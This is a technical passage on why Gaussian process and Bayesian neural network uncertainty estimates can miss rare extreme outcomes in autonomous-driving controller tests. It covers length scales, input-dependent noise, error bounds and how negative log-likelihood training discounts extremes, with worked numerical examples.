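A single scale works well if the function varies equally strongly everywhere. Gramacy fits a GP to eight points on a sine wave of amplitude 5, using a kernel meant for an amplitude of about 2. The predicted mean is almost perfect, but the intervals are too narrow. Estimating the scale implies an amplitude of 5.5 and largely corrects the intervals. Cross-validation, which predicts each outcome from all the others, can also be used to choose the scale. *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (2023) shows examples in which either method improves calibration. However, cross-validation also produces only one scale for all inputs.

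### Length scale and noise

The length scale has a stronger effect on the pattern of uncertainty. At the midpoint of the example, the variance is 0.005 with a length scale of 3, 0.036 with a length scale of 1, and 0.88 with a length scale of 0.3. Outcomes that change quickly favour a short length scale, which raises the fitted variance between training points. But the usual kernels are stationary, meaning the covariance depends only on the difference between two inputs. If a controller responds smoothly at most speeds and erratically in a narrow range, the model uses one compromise length scale for both.

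A long length scale can also make a GP treat real variation as noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted it with the wrong length scales. When they set the length scale to 3, the best-fitting noise level rose to 0.89, and the fitted function varied slowly, with most of the variation left as noise. With a length scale of 0.3, the noise level fell to 0.00005 and the function bent sharply to pass through neighbouring points. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the correct values. But when only ten of 10,000 tests show a sharp change, the other 9,990 largely determine the fit, so the fitted length scale will tend to be long if ordinary driving is smooth.

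Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, prove that the estimated length scale never settles for some very smooth functions. If a function has no components above some maximum frequency, the estimate grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of tests, under both maximum likelihood and cross-validation. This lower bound increases by a factor of only 1.4 between 100 and 10,000 tests. The proofs cover a single input variable, noise-free outcomes and the squared-exponential kernel. They do not apply to a controller that suddenly becomes unstable, but they show that a fitted length scale can depend on the number of tests as well as on the system. Pramanick and Karvonen also warn that too long a length scale makes the model miss local trends and become overconfident.

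Adding the noise variance makes the total predictive uncertainty more uniform. If the variance of the function, $v(x)$, varies fivefold across inputs, from 0.01 to 0.05, and the noise variance is 0.5, the total standard deviation ranges only from 0.71 to 0.74, a difference of 4 percent. It is therefore better to look at $v(x)$ separately to see where the model lacks data, and a GP already computes it.

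### Evenly spread tests with many inputs

The variance depends on distances to the training inputs, so it can differ between two test inputs only if those distances differ. When the inputs have many dimensions, these distances differ little.

Suppose we rescale each of $d$ inputs to run from 0 to 1 and draw two tests uniformly at random. The squared distance between them is a sum of $d$ independent terms, each with a mean of $1/6$ and a variance of $7/180$. The sum has a mean of $d/6$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{7d/180}$, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is $1.18/\sqrt{d}$. This ratio falls from 118 percent with one input to 26 percent with the 20 inputs of the Parking scenario.

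With 20 inputs, no test has a close neighbour either. On average, fewer than one of 10,000 random training tests lies within 0.75 of any given point, and the typical distance between two tests is 1.8. With one input, the nearest of the 10,000 usually lies within 0.0001.

If the length scale is much shorter than these distances, all entries of $\mathbf{k}(x)$ are close to zero and the variance stays near its prior value everywhere. If the length scale is long, thousands of training tests contribute to the prediction, and their combined effect is similar for most test inputs. The average squared distance from a random test input to the training tests is 3.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.33 across test inputs. The average rises to 6.7 for a test with every input at its extreme, but random sampling almost never produces such a test.

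Giving each input its own length scale weakens the effect, because an input that hardly influences the outcome can get a very long length scale and contribute almost nothing to the distance. If only three of 20 inputs matter, distances behave roughly as they would with three inputs. Winkelmann and colleagues' GP had separate length scales, so the number of inputs may not fully explain its apparently uniform uncertainty. Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) argue, more fundamentally, in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* that plain distance is often a poor measure of similarity when there are many inputs. For example, two parking manoeuvres can have nearly identical inputs and still differ in whether the hidden vehicle becomes visible in time.

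### When the variance does rise

GP variance varies clearly when the training tests leave gaps, form clusters or cover only part of the range. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, give an upper limit that depends on how many training tests lie nearby. For a kernel that depends only on distance and decreases with it, and with $m$ training tests within a distance $\rho$ of $x$,

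$$v(x)\le k(0)-\frac{k(\rho)^2}{k(0)+\sigma_n^2/m}$$

where $k(0)$ and $k(\rho)$ are the kernel values at those distances. In the two-point example, the limit at 0.5 is 0.23, well above the true 0.036, because the formula gives no credit for the tests lying on opposite sides. It is more useful as a planning aid, since it shows how many nearby tests are enough to guarantee a given variance. *Posterior Covariance Structures in Gaussian Processes* (2024) likewise uses the length scale and the positions of the training data to identify areas of high and low covariance. With fixed hyperparameters, an engineer can draw such a map before running a single test.

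A map of the predictive variance shows where there were few tests. If a team ran few tests at high speed and the controller also fails at high speed, the variance will be high where the controller fails, but only because the failures happen to be where tests were few. Once the team runs more tests at high speed, the variance there falls, even if every new test ends in a crash.

Gramacy describes how, outside the range of the training data, a GP's predicted mean returns to its prior value and its variance levels off at the prior variance. Suppose nearly all training runs were harmless, so that fitting produced a prior mean of 0.5 m and a total prior standard deviation of 0.5 m. Far from the data, the GP then predicts exactly those values, which puts the probability of straying more than 3 m at 3 in ten million, however unfamiliar the situation. An engineer can avoid such a low estimate by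 setting a larger prior scale based on knowledge of the system. Nemani and colleagues consider this scale important for epistemic uncertainty but difficult to determine from training data alone.

### Noise that depends on the input

The most direct way to let outcomes change the variance locally is to replace the constant $\sigma_n^2$ with a function $\sigma_n^2(x)$. A heteroscedastic GP usually models the logarithm of this function with a second GP, which keeps the noise variance positive and makes it vary smoothly with the input. The matrix $\sigma_n^2 I$ then becomes a diagonal matrix with a separate noise variance for each training point, and the total variance becomes $v(x)+\sigma_n^2(x)$.

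In *Heteroskedasticity*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Gramacy explains why this is harder to fit. With only one run at each input, a noisy outcome cannot be distinguished from a sharp change in the function, so the method works best with repeated runs. Stochastic kriging estimates the noise from these repeats and needs about ten runs per input, so a budget of 10,000 runs would cover only 1,000 inputs. An early method from 1998 instead sampled the unknown noise levels, but its computing time grew with the fourth power of the number of runs.

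A newer method by Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski fits both GPs by maximising one likelihood and needs no minimum number of repeats. Its computing time depends mainly on the number of distinct inputs. In a constant-noise example with 100 distinct inputs and up to 50 runs at each, using the repeats cut the fitting time from 163 seconds to 0.03 seconds.

Learning how the noise varies with the input can also improve the predicted mean. When Gramacy fitted a constant-noise GP to the motorcycle data, its mean wiggled too much before the impact, where the measurements barely scatter. Gramacy suspects that the GP fitted noise after the impact as signal, and that its stationary kernel applied the resulting short length scale to the whole range.

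The opposite mistake is more dangerous for rare extremes. A GP with input-dependent noise can treat them as noise, as the BNN did in Lane Keeping. As an example, the table compares two noise variances at the input of a single training test, far from all others, in which the car strayed 3.5 m. The prior mean is 0.5 m and the prior variance of the function is 1 m². The NLL values omit the constant.

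| Noise variance (m²) | NLL of the outcome | Predicted mean after training (m) | Probability above 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 3.5 | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 24% |

The likelihood is higher with the large noise variance, although the GP then predicts a harmless mean for a test that has already ended in a lane departure. The predictive distribution is still wide enough to give a 24 percent probability of another departure. A larger kernel scale would also make the outcome more probable, but it would widen the intervals on thousands of ordinary tests, so raising the noise at one place reduces the likelihood less. The second GP's smoothness prior limits how sharply the noise can rise there.

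As with the unstable Lane Keeping runs, repeating the test would help settle the question. If five more runs all end near 3.5 m, a noise variance of 9 m² becomes very implausible and the fit has to move the mean. A safety team may therefore learn more from a few repeats of the tests with the most extreme outcomes than from repeats spread evenly over all inputs.

### Kernels and partitions that vary with the input

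A non-stationary kernel lets correlation fall with distance at different rates in different parts of the input space. If the length scale could be 0.3 where the controller is erratic and 3 where it is smooth, the midpoint variances given earlier suggest that the predicted variance could differ by a factor of about 160 between the two regions for equally spaced tests. Outcomes still affect the variance only through fitting, but erratic outcomes in one region can change the length scale there without changing it elsewhere. This kernel has more hyperparameters, though, and a rare region has few tests from which to learn them.

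Deep kernel learning gets such a kernel by passing the inputs through a neural network and applying a GP to the resulting features. The network can learn that two situations with similar inputs behave differently. But it can also map a dangerous test close to many harmless ones, and the GP will then give that test a small variance too. In NVIDIA's crash study, learned features did not help the GP flag the hardest crashes.

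Li and colleagues compared deep kernel learning, several BNNs and standard GPs at finding the best input of an unknown function within a limited number of tests. The ranking depended heavily on the problem. Infinitely wide neural networks, which are GPs with a fixed non-stationary kernel, did especially well on functions with many input variables. Standard GPs remained competitive on common benchmarks, while deep kernel learning did poorly on some strongly non-stationary problems. The methods were scored on how quickly they found high values, so the results give only indirect evidence on whether the predicted variance is higher where errors are larger.

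A tree-partitioned GP divides the input space into regions and fits a separate GP in each, with its own scale, length scales and noise, so an extreme outcome inflates the variance only in its own region. On the motorcycle data, the model captured the change from low to high to medium noise. Its predictions jump at region borders, though averaging over many possible partitions softens the jumps. Gramacy finds partitioning less satisfactory when the underlying function is smooth and the data are noisy.

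Partitioning also saves computing time. Training an exact GP on $n$ tests takes time proportional to $n^3$ and, as Gramacy stresses in *GP Fidelity and Scale*, memory proportional to $n^2$. For 10,000 tests, the covariance matrix alone takes 800 megabytes. Ten GPs with 1,000 tests each need about a hundredth of the arithmetic of one GP with all 10,000. Guth, Mojahed and Sapsis (2024), in *Quality measures for the evaluation of machine learning architectures*, put the practical limits of exact GPs at roughly 1,000 tests and five inputs. The driving study's GP exceeded both and still trained quickly, so the limit on tests depends on the software and hardware.

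The limit on data is harder to avoid. Parking has 20 inputs, so a region containing only the ten or so critical tests would have twice as many length scales to fit as tests. A workable region would have to include many harmless tests, and their outcomes would again dominate the fit.

### Deep GPs, network means and Student-t processes

A deep GP feeds the output of one GP into another, so the first layer can stretch or compress the input space before the second makes its prediction. This makes the model non-stationary without a hand-designed kernel. The result no longer has an exact formula, and Macali, Soimoiris and colleagues (2025) cite the considerable complexity of inference as a drawback in *Combining Neural Networks with Gaussian Processes for Robust and Interpretable Prediction*. The deep GP in the driving study suggests that greater flexibility does not guarantee useful variation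 in the model's uncertainty.

Macali and colleagues instead keep an exact GP and replace its zero mean with a neural network, training both together. On the vibrations of a simple two-mass structure, the combination had about half the mean squared error of the network alone, but a plain GP did about as well as the combination. They do not report whether the uncertainty was larger where the errors were larger. The network mean probably does little to improve this, because a mean function shifts the prediction but does not appear in $v(x)$. It can affect the variance only by changing which hyperparameters fit best.

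Student-t processes are sometimes recommended because their variance does respond to outcomes, even with a fixed kernel. One arises when the user treats the scale $\tau^2$ as unknown and gives it a prior distribution instead of a single estimate. With an inverse-gamma prior, a common choice with parameters $a/2$ and $b/2$, the predictive variance becomes

$$\frac{b+\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{a+n-2}\;\left(v(x)+\sigma_n^2\right)$$

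where $v(x)$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are the values before scaling. The fraction contains the outcomes but not $x$. An extreme outcome therefore widens every interval by the same factor, as with the maximum likelihood estimate.

The prediction also has heavier tails than a Gaussian, with $a+n$ degrees of freedom. At ten degrees of freedom, the probability of an outcome more than five scale units above the mean is 3 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10 million for a Gaussian. This correction is valuable after a handful of proving-ground tests, but after thousands of simulations the two distributions are practically the same.

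### Error bounds for safety-critical use

A safety case may call for a guarantee that the true function stays within a certain distance of the prediction. Most uniform error bounds for GPs have the form

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\sqrt{\beta\,v(x)}\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ in the permitted range}$$

and hold with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. The factor $\beta$ depends on the amount of data, the range of inputs and assumptions about the function, but not on $x$. The bound is therefore wide or narrow in the same places as the standard deviation.

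Many proofs of error bounds assume that the function belongs to a space of functions defined by the kernel and has a known maximum size in that space. Lederer and colleagues object that the constants in these bounds are very hard to calculate, and that a smoother kernel makes the space smaller. They instead use limits on how steeply the function can change, and they demonstrated a controller based on this approach on a robot arm. An engineer may find a maximum slope easier to judge, though one is hard to state for a controller that can suddenly lose stability.

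The bounds also require correct hyperparameters. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022) gives an example of a GP whose length scale is too long and whose signal variance is too low. The GP's bound widens too slowly away from the data, and most of the true function there lies outside the bound. Wrong hyperparameters are especially likely with few tests, because short and long length scales may then explain the outcomes almost equally well, while maximum likelihood returns only one of them.

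Their solution starts from a probability distribution over the length scales. They choose a lower value $\ell'_i$ and an upper value $\ell''_i$ for each input so that the true length scales probably lie between them. The bound then uses the standard deviation computed with the lower values, $\sqrt{v'(x)}$, multiplied by

$$\gamma\left(\sqrt{\beta_{\max}}+\frac{2\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}{\sigma_n}\right),\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\ell''_i}{\ell'_i}}$$

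where $\beta_{\max}$ is the largest $\beta$ for any length scales in the range and $\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared outcomes. In their experiments, the method performed significantly better than ordinary GPs and than GPs that average over the hyperparameters.

With many inputs or tests, the general formula becomes extremely conservative. If each length scale is uncertain by a factor of two, $\gamma$ is 1.4 for one input but 1,024 for 20. For 10,000 outcomes of typical size 0.5 m and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 m, the second term in the brackets is 1,000. Capone and colleagues note that smaller values often suffice, for example with the squared-exponential kernel or when different length scales give similar means. Even so, the proof assumes that the function is a typical draw from a GP with a stationary kernel, and a controller that is smooth almost everywhere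 but unstable in one small region doesn't meet that assumption.

Fitting only the scale gives some protection against a wrong kernel. Karvonen and colleagues consider noise-free data that cover the input space evenly and a kernel of limited smoothness, such as the Matérn. They prove that, after $n$ tests, the standard deviation can have shrunk faster than the true error by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$. With a fixed scale, the overconfidence can be much worse. Even with a fitted scale, $\sqrt{n}$ grows tenfold between 100 and 10,000 tests, so an error of two standard deviations could become one of 20 without contradicting the theorem. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023) finds that, in practice, fitted GPs are seldom well calibrated and often greatly overestimate the uncertainty.

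Even a correct bound of this kind covers only the function $f$, the part of the outcome that the listed inputs determine. If sensor noise determines whether a controller recovers or fails, the average outcome can lie well within a narrow bound even though some runs leave the lane.

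## Using a Bayesian neural network: why it may treat rare extremes as noise

A BNN with a variance output can represent this kind of randomness, but it can also treat errors that are not random as noise. In Lane Keeping, the network predicted a wide spread for the unstable runs, but its mean did not follow them. The training loss encourages this, whether or not the network is Bayesian.

### Where the variance comes from

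The epistemic part of a BNN's variance is the spread of the means that its sampled networks predict. Practitioners obtain these networks in several ways:

- Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution, independent of the others. Training fits these distributions to the data while keeping them close to the prior, the distribution assumed before any data.
- With Monte Carlo dropout, each pass through the network counts as one draw of the weights. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) introduced this interpretation. Unlike variational inference, the method does not double the number of parameters.
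- A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights, each of which counts as one draw.
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves through the space of possible weights and collects draws from nearly the exact distribution. As Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, point out, every update needs the entire training set, so HMC does not scale to large datasets.

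The number of draws limits how finely the spread can rank inputs. *LatentTrack* (Haq, 2026) uses 100 draws per prediction for most models, while the driving study used 50. If the sampled means are roughly Gaussian, 50 draws estimate their standard deviation with a random error of about 10 percent, so a difference of that size between two tests may come from sampling alone.

With a constant noise variance, the NLL is the squared error divided by a fixed number, plus another fixed number. An extreme outcome can then raise the noise level only for all inputs at once, if at all. To treat the outcome as noise only around its own input, a network needs a variance output and a loss, such as the NLL, that rewards using it. An ordinary, non-Bayesian network can have both, and most of the experiments below used such networks.

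A BNN with constant noise can have predictive uncertainty as uniform as a GP's. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) uses the fact that such a network, with a suitable prior, becomes a GP as its layers grow infinitely wide. At that width, the architecture determines the kernel, and the network's variance has the same limitations as a GP's.

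### Where the weight spread fails

Predictions should vary widely across sampled weights where the network has seen no data, but with two of the most common approximations, they sometimes don't, even in simple cases.

Suppose a team has run many tests at 50 km/h and many at 120 km/h, but none in between. A sensible model would be less certain at 80 km/h than at either tested speed. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that a dropout network with one hidden layer cannot be, provided that dropout leaves the inputs alone. The output of such a network is

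$$f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big),\qquad \psi(a)=\max(0,a)$$

where each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the inputs. Dropout makes the output weights $w_i$ independent of one another, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=\operatorname{Var}[b]+\sum_i\operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big)^2$$

Each squared term is zero on one side of some boundary and curves upwards on the other. A sum of such curves is convex, so between two points it cannot exceed the larger of its values at those points. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m at both tested speeds, it is at most 0.1 m between them. For mean-field variational inference, the variance on certain lines between two points is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends, so the standard deviation here could be up to 0.14 m. A better optimiser or prior cannot remove either limit.

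The proof does not apply to deeper networks, but they can still have the same problem. With two hidden layers, both approximations can represent any continuous mean and variance function, but Foong and colleagues found that training did not produce the right one. Between two clusters of data, the standard deviations were often about a tenth of those from exact inference in an infinitely wide network, and adding layers did not help. When training started from weights that already gave the correct uncertainty between clusters, it removed that uncertainty. In the networks with one or two hidden layers, HMC stayed close to the exact result, so the approximation caused the failure.

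Standard benchmarks can miss this because their test data come from the same regions of the input space as their training data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) shows that mean-field inference does well on a common set of benchmarks but can fail catastrophically when the test data lie between clusters of training data.

More accurate inference does not completely solve the problem. D'Angelo and Henning studied exact inference in infinitely wide networks and HMC in finite ones, and found that common architectures can give uncertainty that does not reflect where the data lie. To explain why, they imagine a model that allows only two functions, which differ everywhere. Enough data from one place will identify the right function, so the uncertainty disappears everywhere, including places with no data.

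Liu and colleagues report a similar problem in a classification task with two clusters. A GP was uncertain far from both clusters, whereas dropout and HMC networks were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes. These networks had no variance output, so this failure involves only the spread of their weights.

### How the loss favours a wider spread over a better mean

Training repeatedly changes the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. How strongly one test pulls on the predicted mean depends on the derivative of its NLL, written $\mathcal L$, with respect to $\mu$. Only the error term, $(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$, contains $\mu$, so

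$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2},\qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean has a magnitude equal to the error divided by the predicted variance. The gradient with respect to the variance is zero when the variance equals the squared error. The table shows the effect for a test with an error of 10, again omitting the constant in the loss.

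| Predicted standard deviation | Loss | Size of the gradient on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 0.01 |

For the extreme test, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 10 cuts the loss from 50 to about 2.8 without improving the prediction. It also cuts the gradient on the mean from 10 to 0.1. An ordinary test with an error of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a gradient of 10, so it pulls on the shared weights 100 times as hard as the extreme one. If the loss were half the squared error, the gradient would equal the error, and the extreme test would pull 100 times as hard as the ordinary one.

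If the network learned to predict the extreme test as well as the ordinary one, the loss on that test would fall further, from 2.8 to −1.8. The likelihood is therefore highest when the mean is right, but widening the spread alone achieves about nine tenths of the possible improvement. If ten tests in 10,000 are like this, learning to predict them as well as the ordinary one lowers the average loss by only another 0.005, which is easy to overlook on a training curve.

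The gradient of 0.1 is small, but the error would eventually disappear if gradient descent adjusted the mean and the logarithm of the variance for this test alone, starting from a standard deviation of 1. The error would take roughly ten times as long to fall below 0.1 as with the squared error loss. In a real network, thousands of other tests affect the same weights, and training may stop long before then.

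A wide spread can also be easier to learn than the correct mean. Suppose the car strays between 3 m and 9 m in an unstable region, depending in a complicated way on speed, curvature and hidden lane markings. The network only has to locate the region to raise the variance there, but it has to learn how the outcome changes within the region to predict the mean correctly.

For a fixed mean, the variance that minimises the average loss at an input is

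$$\sigma^2_{\text{best}}(x)=\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)+\big(\mathbb E[y\mid x]-\mu(x)\big)^2$$

The first term is the real noise, and the second is the squared error of the predicted mean. The variance output combines the two, so uncertainty labeled "aleatoric" can include a large error that more training or more data would remove.

Bayesian weights do not change this argument much. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) forecasts time series with a Bayesian output layer. Its training loss is averaged over sampled weights, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. With an ordinary NLL, each sampled network would still contribute a gradient divided by its predicted variance. A deep ensemble has the same weakness. If every network treats the same runs as noise, their means agree and the epistemic part of the variance stays small.

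### Extremes that the inputs do not separate

Suppose that 1 outcome in 100 is 10, the rest are 0, and nothing in the listed inputs distinguishes the extreme runs. The best Gaussian then has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of $0.01\times 10^2-0.1^2=0.99$, so its standard deviation is about 1. The probability of an outcome above 5 is

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{5-0.1}{0.995}\right)\approx 4\times10^{-7}$$

Under the Gaussian, the chance is about 4 in ten million, while the true chance is 1 in 100. An engineer who relied on the Gaussian would underestimate the chance by a factor of more than 20,000.

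Here the network learned the correct mean, 0.1, and the correct standard deviation. Training on squared error would give the same mean. The mistake comes from describing two separate kinds of outcome with a single bell curve, so longer training or a larger network would not help.

### How hard inputs drop out of training

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that the weak gradient can stop a network from learning even a simple pattern. They trained an ordinary network with a variance output on the sine curve $y=0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. After ten million updates with the NLL, the network fitted much of the curve badly. A network trained on the squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates.

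The failure persisted across random seeds, network architectures and optimisers. In the optimiser comparison, no setting brought the RMSE below 0.1 within two million updates, although 0.01 was achievable.

The network first learned roughly the best straight line and raised its variance to match the remaining errors. This state was stable because errors above and below the line cancelled out. The network then began to fit the curve from one side, and the predicted variance fell wherever the fit improved. Once the predicted standard deviation in the fitted part reaches 0.01, while typical errors elsewhere are still about 0.28, each fitted point has about 800 times the weight of an unfitted one, so training keeps refining what the network already predicts well.

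Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a change in how often training samples each point. The gradient of the NLL with respect to the mean is the same, up to a constant factor, as the gradient of the squared error on data drawn with probability

$$\tilde p(x)\propto\frac{p(x)}{\sigma^2(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the actual frequency of the input. In the sine example, the effective probability of sampling a point in the badly fitted region fell to about $10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ under uniform sampling.

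Extremes are at a further disadvantage because they are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 driving tests have a predicted standard deviation of 3 m and the rest have 0.1 m. The 10 extreme tests make up 1/1,000 of the data, but the formula gives them only about 1/900,000 of the effective sampling.

The researchers found the same pattern in simulated robotics. In the ObjectSlide dataset, a network had to predict how an object would move after an agent's action. When trained with the NLL, the network predicted the easy cases very accurately but largely ignored some of the others by giving them a high variance. The researchers found that these ignored cases were the most important to model correctly, because they captured non-trivial physical interactions. The test RMSE was 0.0192 with the NLL and 0.0068 with the squared error. In a more complex task, where a robot arm picks up and places objects, training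 with the NLL effectively never sampled some training points.

Across 12 standard regression datasets, the network trained with NLL had an RMSE statistically indistinguishable from the best method's on five. The network trained with squared error did so on all 12. Training a network to output a variance can therefore make its mean less accurate on ordinary data too, though not on every dataset.

### Flexible networks and the choice between signal and noise

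A large enough network can also make the opposite mistake and memorise every training outcome. In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) studied models with more parameters than data points, in which one network predicts the mean and another predicts the noise. At one extreme, the mean passed through every outcome and the predicted noise shrank towards zero. At the other, the mean was flat and the model attributed all the variation to noise.

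Which of these happened depended on regularisation, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small and its predictions smooth. Without any penalty on the mean, the model memorised the data. When the noise network was weakly regularised, even a tiny penalty on the mean could flatten it. The models switched abruptly between memorising the data and fitting a flat mean as the two penalties varied. A good fit, where the mean follows the main pattern and the variance follows the real noise, occurred only in a region between these two behaviours. The same happened on simulated data, four standard datasets and a climate dataset.

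To explain the switch, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the networks with smooth functions and derived the conditions that the best functions must satisfy. If a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the slope of the mean applies equally across the input space, one condition is

$$\frac{\mu(x)-y(x)}{\sigma^2(x)}=\frac{2\lambda}{p(x)}\,\nabla^2\mu(x)$$

The left side is the NLL gradient from above. On the right, $\nabla^2\mu(x)$ measures how sharply the mean curves, and $p(x)$ is how common inputs like $x$ are. At the best fit, the pull of the data balances the penalty's pull towards a flat function.

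The right side is divided by $p(x)$, so the penalty has more effect on rare inputs. For the same curvature, the ratio of error to variance is 100 times larger where inputs are 100 times rarer. The penalty therefore suppresses a sharp rise in the mean for a handful of unstable runs.

The equation also suggests why the switch is abrupt. If the variance matches the squared error, the data's pull on the mean is 1 divided by the error, so it weakens as the error grows. Once the penalty starts to flatten the mean, the errors grow, and the weaker pull allows the mean to flatten further.

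These models were not Bayesian and represented only aleatoric uncertainty, but the result is still relevant to BNNs because a Gaussian prior on the weights acts like a penalty on their size. By choosing a prior, an engineer also affects, perhaps unknowingly, how readily the network treats variation as noise.

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues extend the theory in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025). They prove that without regularisation, no finite pair of mean and noise functions minimises the loss, and that penalising only one of the two functions does not solve this. They also report that results vary substantially between repeated training runs. Two engineers with the same data and settings could therefore reach different conclusions about which data points are noise.

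### Recent evidence for and against

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest counter-evidence in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. They generally did not see the optimisation problem that Seitzer and colleagues describe. Networks with a variance output performed well if they were trained until the mean stopped improving and the variance was then corrected using a separate dataset. On ten properties of small molecules, the average error of a network trained with the ordinary NLL ranged from 43 percent lower to 7 percent higher than with a constant-noise network.

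This suggests that some of the reported failures come from stopping training too early. But an average over all molecules is only weak evidence about the few worst cases, and the sine network failed even after a very long training run.

Jordahn and colleagues also found that, without the separate dataset, the predicted variance shrank almost to zero, because a large network can fit every training outcome. Once the error is zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is $1/(2\sigma^2)$, which is always positive and grows as the variance falls, so training keeps reducing the variance. Such a network has memorised the extreme runs instead of treating them as noise, but it may assign a tiny variance to a wrong prediction for a new extreme run.

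In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network 50 times on different samples from six datasets and scored the whole predicted distribution, not just its mean. For single networks and deep ensembles with a variance output, the score varied erratically between runs at certain training-set sizes, while dropout networks were much steadier. On a bicycle-rental dataset with 100 training examples, a single network's score had only a 5.9 percent chance of being within 10 percent of the average over all 50 runs.

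On one dataset, a modified NLL largely removed the problem, while neither longer training nor several restarts fully did. This supports the view that the loss contributes to the instability. The comparison with dropout is harder to interpret because the main text says the dropout networks have no variance output, while the appendix describes a shared design in which every network has one. Zhan and colleagues measured how much results vary between runs and did not test whether the networks ignored extreme outcomes.

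### When discounting extremes is right

If extreme outcomes really are noise, giving them less weight improves the predicted mean. Suppose we measure the same quantity 20 times, ten times with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 m and ten times with one of 3 m. A plain average has a standard error of 0.47 m. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance, as the NLL does, reduces this to 0.03 m.

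*Halo* (2026) provides evidence that this benefit also appears in practice, where learning an input-dependent noise level can improve time-series forecasts even for users who need only the point forecast. Seitzer and colleagues accept that ignoring outliers can be desirable, and note that Kendall and Gal present it as an advantage of the loss. They think the right treatment of high-variance points depends on the task, so the modeller should choose it.

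For safety work, even real noise needs attention. If a controller fails at random in one run out of 100, a low average deviation is correct, but the failures are just as dangerous. Even if the mean is right, we would have to check separately whether a large learned variance can still serve as a warning in that case.

### Telling noise from unlearned structure

An engineer cannot tell from a high learned variance how much of it is noise and how much is error in the mean. As a first check, which needs no new tests, the engineer can train a second network on the same data with squared error as the loss, then compare the two networks' errors on held-out tests where the first predicted a high variance. If the second network's errors are much smaller, the first has missed a pattern. Seitzer and colleagues made a similar comparison on the robot-arm data, using the errors of a squared-error network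 to judge how much weight each point should have received. If the second network does no better, the result is inconclusive, because both networks may have missed the same pattern.

Repeated runs at the same inputs give more direct evidence. Suppose the network predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 for an extreme test, and five reruns with fresh random noise give 9.8, 10.1, 9.9, 10.2 and 10.0. Their variance is 0.025, but the network's predicted noise variance is 100. If the noise were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, five outcomes would be this close together about once in eight million attempts. Almost all of the learned variance is therefore squared error in the predicted mean.

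If the reruns give 0.1, 0, 9.8, −0.1 and 0.2, the listed inputs do not determine the outcome. One harmless rerun of a failed test is enough to show this. To estimate how often the failure occurs, the engineer should count only the reruns, because the original run was chosen because it failed. If all five reruns fail, the failure probability at that input is at least 55 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

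The reruns must vary everything that the listed inputs do not fix. If all five use the same random seed or the same dry road, they will give the same result even when the outcome varies in ordinary use. A fully deterministic simulator whose inputs are all listed produces no noise, so any variance the network learns comes from a pattern it has missed.

More tests nearby can show whether an extreme belongs to a larger pattern. Take two tests with inputs $x$ and $x'$, the same noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ and independent noise, and let $f$ be the true average outcome. Then

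$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(y-y')^2\big]=\sigma_n^2+\tfrac12\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)^2$$

If $f$ is continuous, the second term shrinks towards zero as the inputs move closer together, and only the noise remains. Suppose half the average squared difference is 40 for speeds 10 km/h apart, 6 for 1 km/h apart and 0.1 for 0.1 km/h apart. The outcomes then follow a steep but learnable pattern. If the value instead stays at 40, the cause is either noise or a pattern finer than the spacing, and we can tell which by rerunning identical inputs.

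With 15 or 20 inputs, a dataset that covers the whole space contains almost no pairs of nearby points, so the team has to run these neighbouring tests deliberately. Adding them to the training data may not correct the mean, because the NLL can give them little weight too. The team may need to train the next model with a different loss or give these tests more weight.

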